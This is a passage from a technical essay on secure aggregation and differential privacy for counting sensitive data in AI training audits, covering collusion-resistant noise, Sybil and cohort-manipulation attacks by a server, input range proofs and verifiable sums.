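Honest contributors can prepare for colluders as they do for dropouts, by adding more noise from the start. Let n be the number of contributors, t the number who may collude, and σ² the noise variance that a curator would use. The shares of the n − t honest contributors have to add up to a variance of at least σ², so each share needs a variance v of

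v ≥ σ²/(n − t).

Capano and colleagues give the same formula. If nobody colludes, the published total has a noise variance of nσ²/(n − t), which is more than necessary. The possibility of collusion therefore reduces either privacy or accuracy. The table shows both outcomes for the medical-records count.

| Contributors who collude | ε with ordinary noise shares | Standard deviation of the published total if larger shares keep ε at 0.53 |
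|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 10 |
| 500 (5%) | 0.54 | 10.3 |
| 3,333 (a third) | 0.65 | 12.2 |
| 5,000 (half) | 0.75 | 14 |
| 9,000 (90%) | 1.7 | 32 |
| 9,900 (99%) | 5.8 | 100 |
| 9,999 (all but one) | 103 | 1,000 |

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Cleo holds medical records. With ordinary noise shares, the total can raise that estimate to at most about 19% if half the contributors collude, 38% if 90% do, and 97% if 99% do. The noise does not drop suddenly when half the contributors collude, and a coalition of two-thirds would raise ε only to about 0.93.

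The last column shows that the error stays modest until the coalition is very large. A count of 1,200 is about as useful with a standard deviation of 14 as with 10. But to be safe against 9,999 colluders, each contributor has to add noise with a variance of 100, as much as a curator would add to the whole total. This is equivalent to the local model, and the total has a standard deviation of 1,000.

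A sensible setting between these extremes allows for no more colluders in the noise than the encryption can withstand. The 2017 masking protocol tolerates 3,333 contributors colluding with a malicious server, as well as 3,333 dropouts. As Capano and colleagues note, dropouts must also be subtracted from the denominator, so each share needs a variance of 100/3,334, or about 0.03. If everyone is present and honest, the total has a standard deviation of 17. If the encryption fails, these larger shares are still far too small to protect single reports, which would have an ε of about 47.

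Sedimo and colleagues build this correction into *Distributed HDMM*. They write θ for the largest fraction of contributors that may be corrupt, so (1 − θ)n plays the role of n − t. In their algorithm and privacy proof, each contributor's noise has the parameter

γ²Δ² / (2(1 − θ)nρ),

where γ is the factor by which contributors scale up their answers before rounding. With θ = 5%, this adds about 5% to the variance and less than 3% to the standard deviation. In their tests, the error grew slowly up to θ = 30%, where the formula implies an increase of about 20%.

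The paper's prose puts θ in the numerator instead, which must be a mistake, because contributors who expected no corruption would then add no noise. With θ = 5%, a programmer who followed the prose would add a twentieth of the noise a curator would use. In the medical-records count, ε would then be about 2.5 instead of 0.53.

Stevens and colleagues instead leave the noise as it is and state a privacy loss twice what it would be if everyone were honest. This covers any coalition of fewer than half the contributors. For the medical-records count, a developer who allows for 5,000 colluders can either keep the noise's standard deviation at 10 and promise an ε of 0.75, or raise it to 14 and promise 0.53. The second option protects contributors better but makes the count slightly less accurate.

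### The cost in model training

Training a model tolerates much less extra noise. Capano and colleagues trained a small neural network of about 90,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test set. Each round used 100 contributors drawn from 1,000. Federated training without differential privacy reached 92.3% accuracy, while guessing would give about 10%. The table shows accuracy at three levels of privacy, with a δ of one in 100,000.

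| Source of the noise | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jointly sampled draw that no contributor knows | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Contributors, allowing for half to collude | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Contributors, allowing for all but one to collude | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Local model | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

Protecting against collusion by half the contributors lowers accuracy by 7 percentage points at ε = 1, but by only about 2 or 3 at the weaker privacy levels. Protecting against collusion by all but one makes the model nearly useless at ε = 1. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, accuracy at ε = 1 was 78.0% with jointly sampled noise, 69.5% with protection against half colluding, and 13.1% with protection against all but one colluding.

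Allowing for collusion by all but one contributor did worse than the local model, which is odd because the formula suggests that the two should need about the same noise. Capano and colleagues explain that the total noise exceeded the local model's. But the order reversed for the digits at ε = 8, and the results depended heavily on tuning. At ε = 3, a poor choice of the maximum update size lowered the result by 17 points. The gap probably has more to do with this setup than with any general advantage of the local model.

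Most designs that add noise during training ignore collusion because of the cost. Capano and colleagues found this in most of the works they surveyed in which contributors add noise to gradients (the adjustments computed in each round), including the discrete Gaussian design of Kairouz and colleagues. The ε published for these designs therefore holds only if no contributor removes or omits noise. The table for the medical-records count suggests that a few colluders hardly matter, since collusion by 5% of contributors raises ε by about 0.01. Ignoring collusion is more serious if one company controls a large share of the contributors.

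### Does protection against collusion have to cost accuracy?

Beimel and colleagues proved that in some settings it does. Their √n limit for the local model, described in the first section, also applies to protocols in which contributors talk to each other. The argument starts with a contributor who exchanges messages with at most t others. If t contributors can collude, they might include all of those others and see everything this contributor sends. The messages therefore have to be private on their own, as in the local model.

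To avoid this, a contributor needs more than t partners. If all contributors together send fewer than n(t + 1)/4 messages, at least half of them have too few partners. Those contributors are effectively in the local model, and their noise alone produces an error on the order of √n. With 10,000 contributors and up to 5,000 colluders, n(t + 1)/4 is about 12.5 million messages.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

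- Colluders have unlimited computing power, so encryption that is merely infeasible to break does not count.
- Everyone follows the protocol, though colluders pool what they see.
- Who talks to whom does not depend on the answers or on chance.
- The protocol has few rounds. With ℓ rounds, the proven minimum error falls to roughly √n/ℓ.

Hubert Chan, Elaine Shi and Dawn Song strengthened the result in 2012 by removing the limit on the number of rounds.

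A protocol can avoid Beimel and colleagues' bound by sending more messages. They note that a secure protocol can achieve a constant error with a number of messages proportional to n·t, so their limit is close to the best possible. Encryption avoids the bound with far fewer messages. In their example, contributors encrypt their noisy answers, one of them adds up the encrypted values, and everyone helps decrypt the sum. To allow for half the contributors colluding, each adds noise with twice the usual variance, because σ²/(n − t) equals 2σ²/n when t = n/2. The number of messages is proportional to n, while a protocol without encryption would need a number proportional to n² for a similar error in a fixed number of rounds.

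Encryption can help even when all but one contributor colludes. Beimel and colleagues point out that if the published result is differentially private and a protocol computes it securely against t colluders, everything the colluders see is differentially private too. The protocol can therefore draw the noise inside the secure computation, so nobody knows its value. If the computation is secure against 9,999 colluders, they face the same noise as any outsider, and the standard deviation can stay at 10. It rises to 1,000 in the earlier table because contributors there know their own noise.

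### Noise that colluders cannot subtract

Joint noise sampling achieves this but takes a lot of computing and communication. *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy* (Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter method. Contributors generate noise for each other, and each recipient chooses which of two values to add.

Suppose Ben prepares noise for Cleo, again with arithmetic modulo 100. He draws two noise values, 4 and −3, and one random mask, 61. He adds the mask to both values and sends 65 and 58 to Cleo through the server, which shuffles them. Cleo picks one at random, say 58, and adds it to their own report. Ben subtracts 61 from his. The mask cancels in the total, leaving the noise value 58 − 61 = −3. Ben doesn't know which value Cleo chose, and the mask hides the noise from Cleo. Every contributor does this with every other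 contributor, in addition to using the usual pairwise masks.

If everyone except Cleo colludes, they still have to guess thousands of Cleo's choices. Their best simple strategy is to subtract the average of the two values in each pair, which removes about half the variance. If the method worked the same way with normally distributed noise, 9,999 colluders in the medical-records count would face a remaining variance of around 50, compared with 0.01 with ordinary noise shares.

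Byrd and colleagues tested the attack in simulated federated learning on census income data, with 99 of 100 contributors colluding to recover the remaining contributor's model weight. Across 1,000 runs with ordinary noise shares, the colluders' estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the true weights (r² = 0.894). With the new method, they accounted for at most 16%, whether the colluders subtracted nothing, one of the two values at random, the difference between them or their average. In both cases, the shared model was about as accurate as it was without noise.

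If Ben disappears after sending his two values, nobody subtracts the 61, and the total is wrong. Byrd and colleagues leave dropouts to future work and recommend the method for organisations, not phones. The number of noise values grows with the square of the number of contributors, so a single question to 10,000 people requires nearly 200 million. The most important gap for a developer's contributors is that the server does the shuffling. To withstand an extreme attack, in which the server floods the count with contributors it controls, the method would need a secure shuffling protocol, which Byrd and colleagues did not implement.

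Bindschaedler and colleagues had already proposed a design for a less trustworthy server. Neither the server nor any contributor knows how much noise a given contributor adds, and a server that tries to tamper with the noise will almost certainly be caught. As Capano and colleagues describe it, each contributor prepares several noise values, and the server sends an encrypted list of ones and zeros that selects among them. They found that only designs that add noise once, to the finished model, use such methods, because repeating the selection in every training round would add too much overhead. A one-off count also needs noise only once, so it avoids that overhead.

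Having fewer parties add the noise also reduces the extra noise needed to guard against collusion. The method in which each of two servers adds the full noise extends to m servers and still needs only one of them to be honest. The noise in the medical-records count then has a standard deviation of 10√m, or 32 for ten servers. In model training, Capano and colleagues report that accuracy is about 5 percentage points lower with ten servers, and about 10 lower with a hundred, than with jointly sampled noise.

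### Noise from contributors who are absent

Yıldırım and colleagues address a further problem with repeated computations. In their system, 100 people train a model together, but only five, chosen at random, contribute to each round. The model stays encrypted throughout. When the contributors want to inspect it, the server adds noise to an encrypted copy, which they jointly decrypt. Even 99 colluding contributors cannot remove the noise, because only the server knows it.

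To compare this with ordinary noise shares, the researchers ran attacks and estimated ε from the attacks' success. With ordinary shares, the estimate was 9.1 after 500 rounds. When the server added the noise and only the final model was published, it was 6.0. When the noisy model was published after every round, it was 8.4, so most of the improvement came from publishing only the final model. The researchers simulated the encryption because real encrypted training would have been too slow for the thousands of runs they needed.

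These results assume that the server does not collude. If it did, it could subtract the noise it added, and 99 colluding contributors could then work out the remaining contributor's update exactly. Yıldırım and colleagues think collusion is unlikely because large, regulated institutions usually run such servers. But contributors who want protection from a developer need it when the developer runs the server.

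The five contributors in each round could add the noise instead, but this fails when Cleo is not one of them. All the noise then comes from colluders, who can remove it and see the exact model, which still contains traces of Cleo's data from earlier rounds. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore propose that all 100 contributors, including those who sat out the round, send encrypted noise whenever the model is published. Every published version then includes Cleo's noise.

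This protection is much weaker than with an honest server. Colluders supply 99 of the 100 noise shares, so the noise that hides one person's contribution has only a hundredth of the variance. The researchers have not tested this version. A single count does not need it, because a total that leaves out Cleo's answer contains nothing about Cleo. It would matter for an audit that keeps updating one figure, such as a running average.

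### Twenty hospitals and ten million phones

Yıldırım and colleagues distinguish between a few large institutions that each hold many people's data and a vast number of devices that each hold one person's. Collusion affects these two settings very differently. Suppose 20 hospitals count the patients whose records went into a training set, and 10 million phones each answer one yes-or-no question. In both cases a curator would add noise with a standard deviation of 10, which gives each patient or phone owner an ε of 0.53.

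| | 20 hospitals | 10 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one ordinary noise share | 2.2 | 0.003 |
| ε if half collude | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ε if all but one collude | 2.5 | about 52,000 |
| Standard deviation of the total if the noise allows for half | 14 | 14 |
| Standard deviation of the total if the noise allows for all but one | 45 | 32,000 |

The hospitals can fully protect their patients with little loss of accuracy. If the total is 60,000 patients, a standard deviation of 45 hardly matters, so each hospital can add all the noise its own patients need without relying on anyone else. Even with ordinary noise shares, if only one hospital is honest, its patients keep some protection.

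Noise meant to hide single patients does little to hide a whole hospital's report, so the hospital has to rely on the other 19 not to collude. With so few contributors, that assumption may be fragile. Under the higher threshold of the 2017 protocol, a malicious server needs eight colluders to read individual reports, and a single hospital chain might own eight of the 20 hospitals.

However, the hospitals know who the others are, so they can consider which of them might collude. The framework of Li and colleagues lets them list the inputs to protect and the possible coalitions, instead of setting one maximum number of colluders, and calculates how much secret randomness they need. It assumes that a trusted party hands out the keys in advance. Twenty hospitals could also use the method of Byrd and colleagues, because they would exchange only 760 noise values per question.

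With 10 million phones, pairwise noise would require about 200 trillion values, and no one can list the plausible coalitions. Adding enough noise to protect each phone even if all the others collude is acceptable only when the answer is common. A standard deviation of 32,000 is less than 3% of a count of 1.2 million, but it would hide a group of 500. For rare data, phone owners have to rely on many strangers being honest. That seems safe if the strangers are real people, since a coalition of half the phones would need 5 million of them and would still raise ε only to 0.75. But the protocol identifies participants only by their keys, and one party can create millions of keys.

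## Can the developer fake an honest majority?

A developer that runs the server can often control most of the participants in a count, either by creating fake ones, called Sybil contributors, or by picking real ones who collude with it. The thresholds in the previous sections are all fractions of the participants, so they do not help if the developer controls nearly all of them.

### One person among 999 fakes

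Suppose the developer puts the medical-records question to a cohort (the group that takes part in one count) made up of Cleo and 999 Sybil contributors. The count uses the 2017 masking protocol with its higher threshold, which is 667 for a cohort of 1,000. All 1,000 publish keys, exchange shares and sign the same list of participants, and nobody drops out. Cleo's software detects no problem, because the cohort is large and every signature is valid.

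The Sybil contributors answer 0 and add no noise, so the total is Cleo's answer plus Cleo's noise share. If 1,000 people split the noise a trusted curator would add, which has a variance of 100, each share has a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.3. A developer that reads any total above 0.5 as a yes will guess Cleo's answer correctly about 94% of the time. Cleo's ε is about 22 instead of the expected 0.53.

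In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe the same attack, with one real value among simulated zeros. They work at Google, which runs some of the largest systems of this kind, and they write that robustness to Sybil attacks "continues to be a major challenge" for cryptographic secure aggregation. Their March 2025 revision keeps that sentence. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) calls a scalable defence an open problem.

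*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2023) had already shown that the threat is practical in federated learning. Its attack uses Sybil devices to get past both protections. The paper concludes that people should take part only if they trust the server or if their own noise is enough to protect them. Relying on one's own noise is the local model, which would keep Cleo's ε at 0.53 but give an honest count of 1,000 people a standard deviation of 316.

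Someone else can supply the noise with much less loss of accuracy. Willow does not check identities, so Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest that a group the contributors mostly trust, such as the decryption committee, submit noise the way contributors submit answers. The verifiers can check that the server included it. If an auditor that does not collude with the developer supplied the full noise a curator would add, Cleo would keep an ε of 0.53 even among 999 fakes. However, whoever supplies the noise has to send as many numbers as a report contains, which reduces Willow's advantage for long reports.

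### Choosing who takes part

The developer may not need fake accounts if it can choose among real ones. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100,000 people, 99% of them honest. The 1,000 dishonest people are more than enough to fill a cohort of a few hundred.

Lotto prevents the server from choosing who takes part in a round. Each contributor feeds the current round number and a secret key into a verifiable random function, which produces a random-looking number and a proof that the contributor computed it correctly. Contributors whose number falls below a cut-off take part, and the others in the cohort check their proofs. Because the numbers depend on secret keys, the developer cannot predict which honest contributors will be selected in which round. Contributors also refuse a round number they have seen before, so the developer cannot reuse a draw that suited it.

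Suppose 1,000 of 200,000 contributors collude and the developer wants a cohort of 200. Lotto sets the cut-off so that about 260 people qualify, in case too few turn up. On average, 1.3 of them are colluders. The developer may discard the surplus, and a dishonest one would discard honest people, but very few colluders would have qualified. Jiang and colleagues put the chance that colluders make up more than 5% of the cohort at about 1 in 8 million. If the developer picked the cohort itself, it could include more than 5% colluders every time.

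The cut-off depends on the size of the population, which the developer announces. If the developer announced 1,000 people instead of 200,000, each contributor would have a 26% chance of qualifying. About 260 of the 1,000 colluders would qualify, enough to take all 200 places. The contributor's software therefore does not take part when the announced population is below a minimum fixed beforehand. Participants also sign the list they received and compare it with everyone else's.

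In tests with up to 700 simulated contributors, Lotto lengthened training rounds by at most about 10%. In a calculation for one training task, it kept ε at 1.8, compared with 265 if a malicious server chose the participants.

A fair draw still reflects the mix of registered accounts, however, so if 999 of every 1,000 are fake, it will produce cohorts like Cleo's. Jiang and colleagues think registering that many fakes would cost too much, because key registries usually ask for a verifiable identifier. Hong Kong's post office, for example, requires a personal ID for its digital certificates. That argument works only if the developer does not run the registry. The registry matters more in small audits. With a few hundred contributors, everyone can take part, so there is no draw to protect them and the registry has to keep the fakes out.

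### Making the cohort smaller

A server can also shrink an honest cohort by claiming that people dropped out. The 2017 protocol's threshold limits this. Willow has no such limit on its own. Its verifiers can count the contributors in a sum, but that count includes Sybils, so a minimum cohort size protects Cleo only if someone has checked that the members are real.

The server keeps this power even if the addition moves into secure hardware, because it still decides which reports reach the hardware. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes a server that can shrink each cohort to the smallest permitted size or exclude the same people every time. In the paper's example, 25 of 75 contributors hold pictures of trucks, the server selects the other 50, and the resulting model is bad at recognising trucks. A developer could keep clinics out of a medical-records count in the same way.

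Small differences between cohorts can also expose individual data. *Armadillo* (2025), a protocol for secure aggregation, cites earlier work in which a server learned individual data by comparing sums over many rounds with badly chosen cohorts. Each run needs fresh noise, even when the developer repeats a question. Eichner and colleagues explain that if the noise is reused and the developer repeats the count without Cleo, the identical noise cancels in the difference, which reveals Cleo's contribution. Because the developer can average fresh noise away over many runs, someone else has to limit the number of runs.

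### Different questions for different people

A malicious server can single out one person's contribution even when every participant is real and honest. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed this for federated learning. The server sends the target a normal model and everyone else an altered one that makes their updates zero. The sum is then the target's update, however many people take part. Perfect cryptography would not prevent this, because the server manipulates the inputs before secure aggregation adds them up.

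People whose whole update was zero might notice. In a less visible version of the attack, the server suppresses only a few values, such as two out of millions, and uses them to test whether the target's data has a chosen property. Pasquini and colleagues used this version to detect whether the target had just trained on a particular image. Accuracy was about 99% with up to 128 images at a time and stayed above 96% in the worst setting they tried.

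In a count, the developer could do the equivalent by asking Cleo about medical records and the other 9,999 contributors about something none of them has. The total would be Cleo's answer plus noise. Unlike Sybil contributors, though, the others are honest and still add their noise shares, so the noise has its full standard deviation of 10 and Cleo's ε stays at 0.53. This holds only if the contributors' software fixes the amount of noise. If the developer's instructions could change it, the developer could switch off everyone else's noise. Pasquini and colleagues add that anything that does leak can be traced to one known person instead of a crowd.

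They propose two ways to make sure that everyone answers the same question:

- Each contributor signs a short fingerprint of the question, and all of them compare fingerprints before answering. This takes an extra round of messages, unless they do it while exchanging keys.
- Each pair derives its masks from the question as well as from their shared secret. Ana's and Ben's masks then cancel only if both received the same question. Otherwise the total is a meaningless number. This needs no extra round.

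Both need a trustworthy directory of keys, as the 2017 protocol does. *Armadillo* has the committee that helps with decryption compare the fingerprints and leave out anyone whose fingerprint differs from the majority's.

None of these checks detects bad questions. The developer could ask all 10,000 contributors whether they hold records from one named clinic, and only that clinic could say yes. Noise would still protect the clinic, and publishing a log of questions before the count would let anyone object.

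*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes another defence, which releases the total for each item in a report only if enough honest contributors supplied a non-zero value for it. This holds even if the server is malicious, but it requires showing the server which items in each report are non-zero. That may be acceptable for model updates. In a yes-or-no count, however, it would reveal each contributor's answer.

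### Checking that contributors are real

Some claims of Sybil resistance are only about impersonation. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025) says its protocol resists Sybil attacks because participants sign their messages, but it uses the term for attacks in which someone impersonates a particular honest user. Signatures can stop the developer from posing as Ben, but not from registering 999 fake users. A public log of keys doesn't prevent this either, because it only ensures that Cleo sees the same directory as everyone else, and that directory can include the fakes.

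Somebody therefore has to check the people or institutions taking part. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) uses an identity registry that rejects Sybil registrations, and its aggregator discards updates from anyone the registry has not admitted. The registry is meant to stop fake participants from influencing the model, and the paper relies on secure aggregation and differential privacy to keep updates private. The same registry would also help protect privacy by keeping the developer from adding fake participants. Such a registry is easiest to build for hospitals, which are few and usually licensed.

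Phones and laptops can use device attestation, in which the hardware confirms that it is genuine and is running a particular program. The developer would then need a real device for each fake contributor. If the program also kept its noise secret from the device's owner, even fake contributors would add noise that the developer could not subtract. But contributors would have to trust the manufacturer, and some developers make devices themselves.

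The most serious dependency is the program on Cleo's own machine. If the developer wrote it, it could send Cleo's answer elsewhere before masking it. Published source code helps only if contributors can confirm that their copy was built from it. Daly and colleagues say this is possible but difficult, and note that some federated learning systems remain closed. A public log of released versions would also make it harder for the developer to give Cleo a version that other contributors don't get.

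| What the developer controls | Defence | Who contributors rely on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of contributors | Independent identity registry, device attestation | The registry, the device manufacturer |
| Choice of cohort or committee | Random draw that participants can check, minimum population | The registry, which keeps the share of fakes low |
| Reports of who dropped out | Minimum cohort size, signed lists | Enough honest participants |
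| Distribution of keys | Independent directory with a public log | The directory and those who check its log |
| The question | Comparison of fingerprints, or masks tied to the question | The directory, or an honest committee |
| Contributors' software | Open source code, public log of versions | People who inspect the code and confirm the copies |

### Contributors who audit the server

Contributors can do some of this checking themselves. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) propose that randomly drawn contributors audit a server that uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can prove which program it runs. They are mainly concerned about a server that restarts the TEE from an old saved state and repeats the same step with a different cohort.

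Each round works roughly as follows:

1. The hardware produces a signed record of its program, the planned cohort and the history so far.
2. Auditors drawn in the previous round check the record. They sign only if they have not already signed for the same point in the history.
3. If enough of them sign, the hardware draws the next auditors at random and adds their names to the record.
4. The cohort checks the proof and only then sends data.

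To run a step twice, the server would need two sets of signatures from the same auditors, and honest auditors sign only once. Takagi and Hasegawa calculated how many auditors are needed to prevent this in a system with 10 million contributors and 10,000 rounds. If 10% of contributors are corrupt and 10% of those available drop out, 129 auditors per round are enough. The chance that the server ever succeeds in repeating a step is then at most 1 in 100 million, as is the chance that missing auditors ever interrupt a round. Each auditor downloads about 5 kilobytes and returns a 64-byte signature. With 129 auditors per round, most contributors would never have to audit during the whole training.

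The weak point is again the list of contributors. The hardware draws auditors from candidates that the server supplies, so the scheme requires a minimum number of candidates. If only half of all contributors are available, the server can put every corrupt one on a half-length list, which doubles their share from 10% to 20%. The proof also assumes that a trusted key registry certifies that the full list is long enough and that the share of malicious contributors on it is below the limit. A developer with enough Sybil contributors would violate the second condition. Client auditing limits what the server can do with a list that meets both conditions, but someone other than the server has to ensure that the list meets them.

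### Who could do this in an audit of training data?

Daly and colleagues would like clients and servers to verify each other's identity through key infrastructure, which would ideally be independent. They would also like users to be able to delegate privacy choices to an organisation they pick. They do not say who should run these services for an audit, but a regulator, a contributors' association and a second company are plausible candidates.

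A regulator might have the legal power to demand the contracts and payment records behind the accounts, and could contact a random sample of the people named, which would make large numbers of fakes hard to hide. But a clinic that had no right to share its records may fear the regulator more than the developer. An association's members would trust it more, though it might know little about contributors who never joined, and its members might prefer a low count. A second company, such as an auditing firm, is the most likely to have the staff to run a server or inspect software, but if the developer pays that company, contributors have reason to doubt its independence.

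Splitting the work between the regulator and the association would help. Suppose the regulator checks the list, the association adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every total, and contributors keep adding their own shares. If the regulator does its job, the noise from real contributors protects Cleo. If it fails and Cleo ends up among 999 fakes, the association's noise still protects Cleo. The developer would need both the regulator and the association to fail. The drawback is that the total noise has a standard deviation of 14 instead of 10.

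A sceptic can reply that this brings back the trusted curator. Cleo cannot see whether the association really adds noise or whether the regulator overlooks fake accounts, just as she could not see what a curator did with her data. If contributors have to trust an outside organisation anyway, they could give it their raw answers and skip the cryptography.

An intruder who breaks into a curator gets all 10,000 answers, including those from past years, while one who breaks into the registry gets only names and keys, which may themselves be sensitive. To expose Cleo, the registry and the developer would have to cooperate before the count, and the signed lists would leave evidence. Bell-Clark and colleagues offer a version of Willow's verification that takes less work but catches a cheating server only with a set probability, such as 90%. They consider it suitable for a server whose operator would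 suffer if caught.

So contributors have to take less on trust, but outsiders can easily check only part of it. They can test a registry by contacting people on its list, but they cannot tell from a total whether the association added its noise. Contributors would be safer if several organisations each added the full amount of noise, like the servers in the previous section. With three such organisations and the contributors' own shares, the standard deviation would be 20.

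## Can an auditor believe the total?

Secure aggregation hides false reports as well as true ones. If an auditor receives a noisy total of 1,200 contributors with medical records, the protocol has protected each contributor's answer, but there may not be that many. Contributors can answer falsely, whoever runs the server can announce a different number, and the answers may describe data that was never used to train the model.

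### One contributor who reports 5,000

Each contributor should send 0 or 1. Suppose someone without medical records sends 5,000. The masks make this report look as random as any other, so the server adds it in and gets 6,200 instead of 1,200. An auditor might find 6,200 suspicious but couldn't tell who caused the error or what the right total was. A false report that produces a plausible total might go unnoticed. For example, the arithmetic wraps around, so with a modulus of 10,001 a report of 9,001 has the same effect as −1,000 and lowers the count to 200.

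A range proof prevents both attacks. It is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden number lies between fixed limits. If the limits are 0 and 1, a dishonest contributor can only give the wrong yes-or-no answer, which changes the total by 1, far less than the noise.

However, the proof doesn't show whether a contributor's answer matches their data. If 300 of the 1,200 contributors with medical records answer no, all 300 pass the check and the total falls to 900.

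Noise also lets cheats distort the count more than they could by lying about their answers alone. In the version with 20-bit reports, a yes counts as 100 and each contributor adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The limits must accept nearly all noise from honest contributors, so they might run from −60 to 160. A contributor whose true answer is no could then send 160 and raise the final count by 1.6 instead of 1. A thousand such cheats could add an extra 600. The possible distortion grows with the amount of noise each contributor adds. If everyone adds enough to withstand collusion by all the others, a single cheat can shift the total by about 60, so the strongest protection against collusion makes the count easier to distort.

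### Checking a report without reading it

In Prio, each server holds only a random-looking share of a report, so it can't see and reject a number that is too large. To check that a value x is 0 or 1, the servers can use the fact that x·(x − 1) is zero only for those two values. A server can compute its share of x − 1 from its share of x, but it can't compute its share of the product alone, because the product includes terms that combine different servers' shares. The contributor therefore supplies the product, also split into random-looking shares.

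In a simplified version of the check, the contributor draws two straight lines that start at random heights at position 0 and reach x and x − 1 at position 1. The contributor multiplies the lines to get a curve, and sends each server shares of the starting heights and of the curve. The servers pick a random position, pool their shares of the three heights there, and check that the heights of the lines multiply to the height of the curve. They also check that the curve is zero at position 1. The random starting heights keep x secret. A contributor with x = 5,000 would have to send a false curve, which can match the true product in at most two positions, so the servers would almost certainly notice.

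According to *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (Talwar, 2022), Prio's check on a report of d numbers adds work for the contributor in proportion to d and communication in proportion to √d. Talwar's method adds no work or communication for the contributor. It limits the report's Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The servers multiply their shares by the same random matrix, which turns a long list into a short one with roughly the same norm. They add noise, combine the short lists and reject the report if the result is too large. Contributors can then send 8 or 16 bits per value, where Prio would need at least 32 and typically 128. However, the check is approximate, so a report somewhat above the limit can pass. The check also reveals a little about each report to the servers, though no more than a differential privacy guarantee allows.

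With a single server, contributors attach zero-knowledge proofs to their masked or encrypted reports. *Armadillo* compares several such designs. EIFFeL, from 2022, can check almost any rule, but each contributor's work grows with the square of the number of contributors. RoFL and one version of ACORN can detect an invalid report but then have to abandon the whole count, so any contributor who objects to an audit question could block the result by sending an invalid report. Another version of ACORN identifies the cheating contributors and removes their reports, which takes 9 to 13 rounds of messages with 1,000 contributors.

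*Armadillo* does the same in three rounds. A contributor reporting about 1,000 numbers needs roughly a second on a recent laptop chip to compute the proofs, and uploads 166 kilobytes. With 16,000 numbers, the proofs take 15 seconds and the upload is 660 kilobytes. For the shorter reports, each contributor adds about 3 milliseconds to the server's work, so 5,000 contributors would take about 15 seconds.

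These guarantees hold only if the server follows the protocol. According to *Armadillo*, some earlier protocols are said to preserve privacy against a malicious server, but nobody has proved that they do so once their input checks are included. Sedimo and colleagues therefore seem optimistic when they describe their malicious-server protocol as compatible with ACORN and EIFFeL. They also write that the checks can "guarantee correctness of client inputs", but the checks can guarantee only that inputs are within a reasonable range.

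*TAPAS* (2026) gives two servers unequal jobs. One receives each contributor's encrypted report, with a proof that the report is properly encrypted and within bounds. The other receives only the random numbers that disguise the report.

### Who checks that the answers are true?

Differential privacy gives contributors one less reason to lie. A clinic that fears exposure can answer yes knowing that the total will hardly change what anyone believes about it. But privacy doesn't remove the motive to lie that a clinic may have if it fears the total itself, for example because a high count could lead the developer to delete all medical data and stop paying for it.

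Someone has to look at the data to find out whether an answer is true. An auditor could have all 10,000 contributors commit to their answers, then pick 200 at random and inspect their data. Committing first prevents the chosen contributors from correcting their answers. If 300 contributors had lied, the auditor would expect to find six of them, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. However, the 200 would lose the protection that led them to take part, because the auditor would see their data.

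### When the company under audit runs the server

A malicious server can announce any total. Sedimo and colleagues accept this because a company normally wants correct statistics, but a company under audit may not. If the developer has said publicly that its data contain few medical records and the count comes to 1,200, it can announce 200 instead. Each contributor knows only their own answer, so none of them can tell that the total is wrong. Even if the developer needs the correct figure internally, it can publish a different one.

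Giving the auditor one of the two servers doesn't solve this. Suppose the servers' shares of the total are 5,700 and 5,501, again with a modulus of 10,001. They add up to 11,201, which becomes 1,200. If the developer reports its share as 4,700 instead of 5,700, the total becomes 200. The auditor can't tell, because the correct share would have looked just as random. Two servers protect privacy as long as one is honest, but a correct total requires both to be honest. Talwar's check has the same limitation, since malicious servers can spoil the result without learning the reports.

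*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes two more attacks on Prio and a related system, Poplar. A corrupt server can make an honest contributor fail the input check, which excludes their answer. It can also work with a corrupt contributor to get an invalid report, such as the 5,000, accepted. The honest server can't distinguish either attack from a normal run.

### Checking the sum

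Contributors can make a false sum detectable by publishing commitments to their reports. In a Pedersen commitment, which Biswas and Cormode use, a contributor with report x picks a random number r and publishes g^x · h^r, where everyone knows g and h. In a toy version, g is 2, h is 3 and the arithmetic is modulo 23.

| Contributor | Answer x | Random number r | Commitment 2^x · 3^r |
|---|---|---|---|
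| Ana | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Together | 2 (sum) | 10 (sum) | 9 (product) |

Multiplying the commitments adds up the answers and the random numbers inside them. If the contributors also send their random numbers through secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum of those numbers, 10. It publishes that sum and the total of the answers, 2. Anyone can then calculate 2² · 3¹⁰, which is 9, and compare it with the product of the commitments. If the developer announces a total of 3 instead, the calculation gives 18, which doesn't match the product.

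With numbers this small, the developer could find a different random sum that makes the false total fit. For example, a total of 3 with a random sum of 3 also gives 9. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to find such a match. In a count with noise, contributors commit to their noisy reports, so the commitments fix the noisy total exactly.

*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses signatures for the same purpose. Each contributor signs their report. The server adds up the masked reports and combines the signatures into one that is valid only for the true sum. The contributors check it using everyone's public keys, and an auditor with those keys could do the same. Bottoni and colleagues tested the method on models with millions of parameters. It requires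 a public directory of keys and a trusted party to generate the system's public settings, although that party can go offline afterwards.

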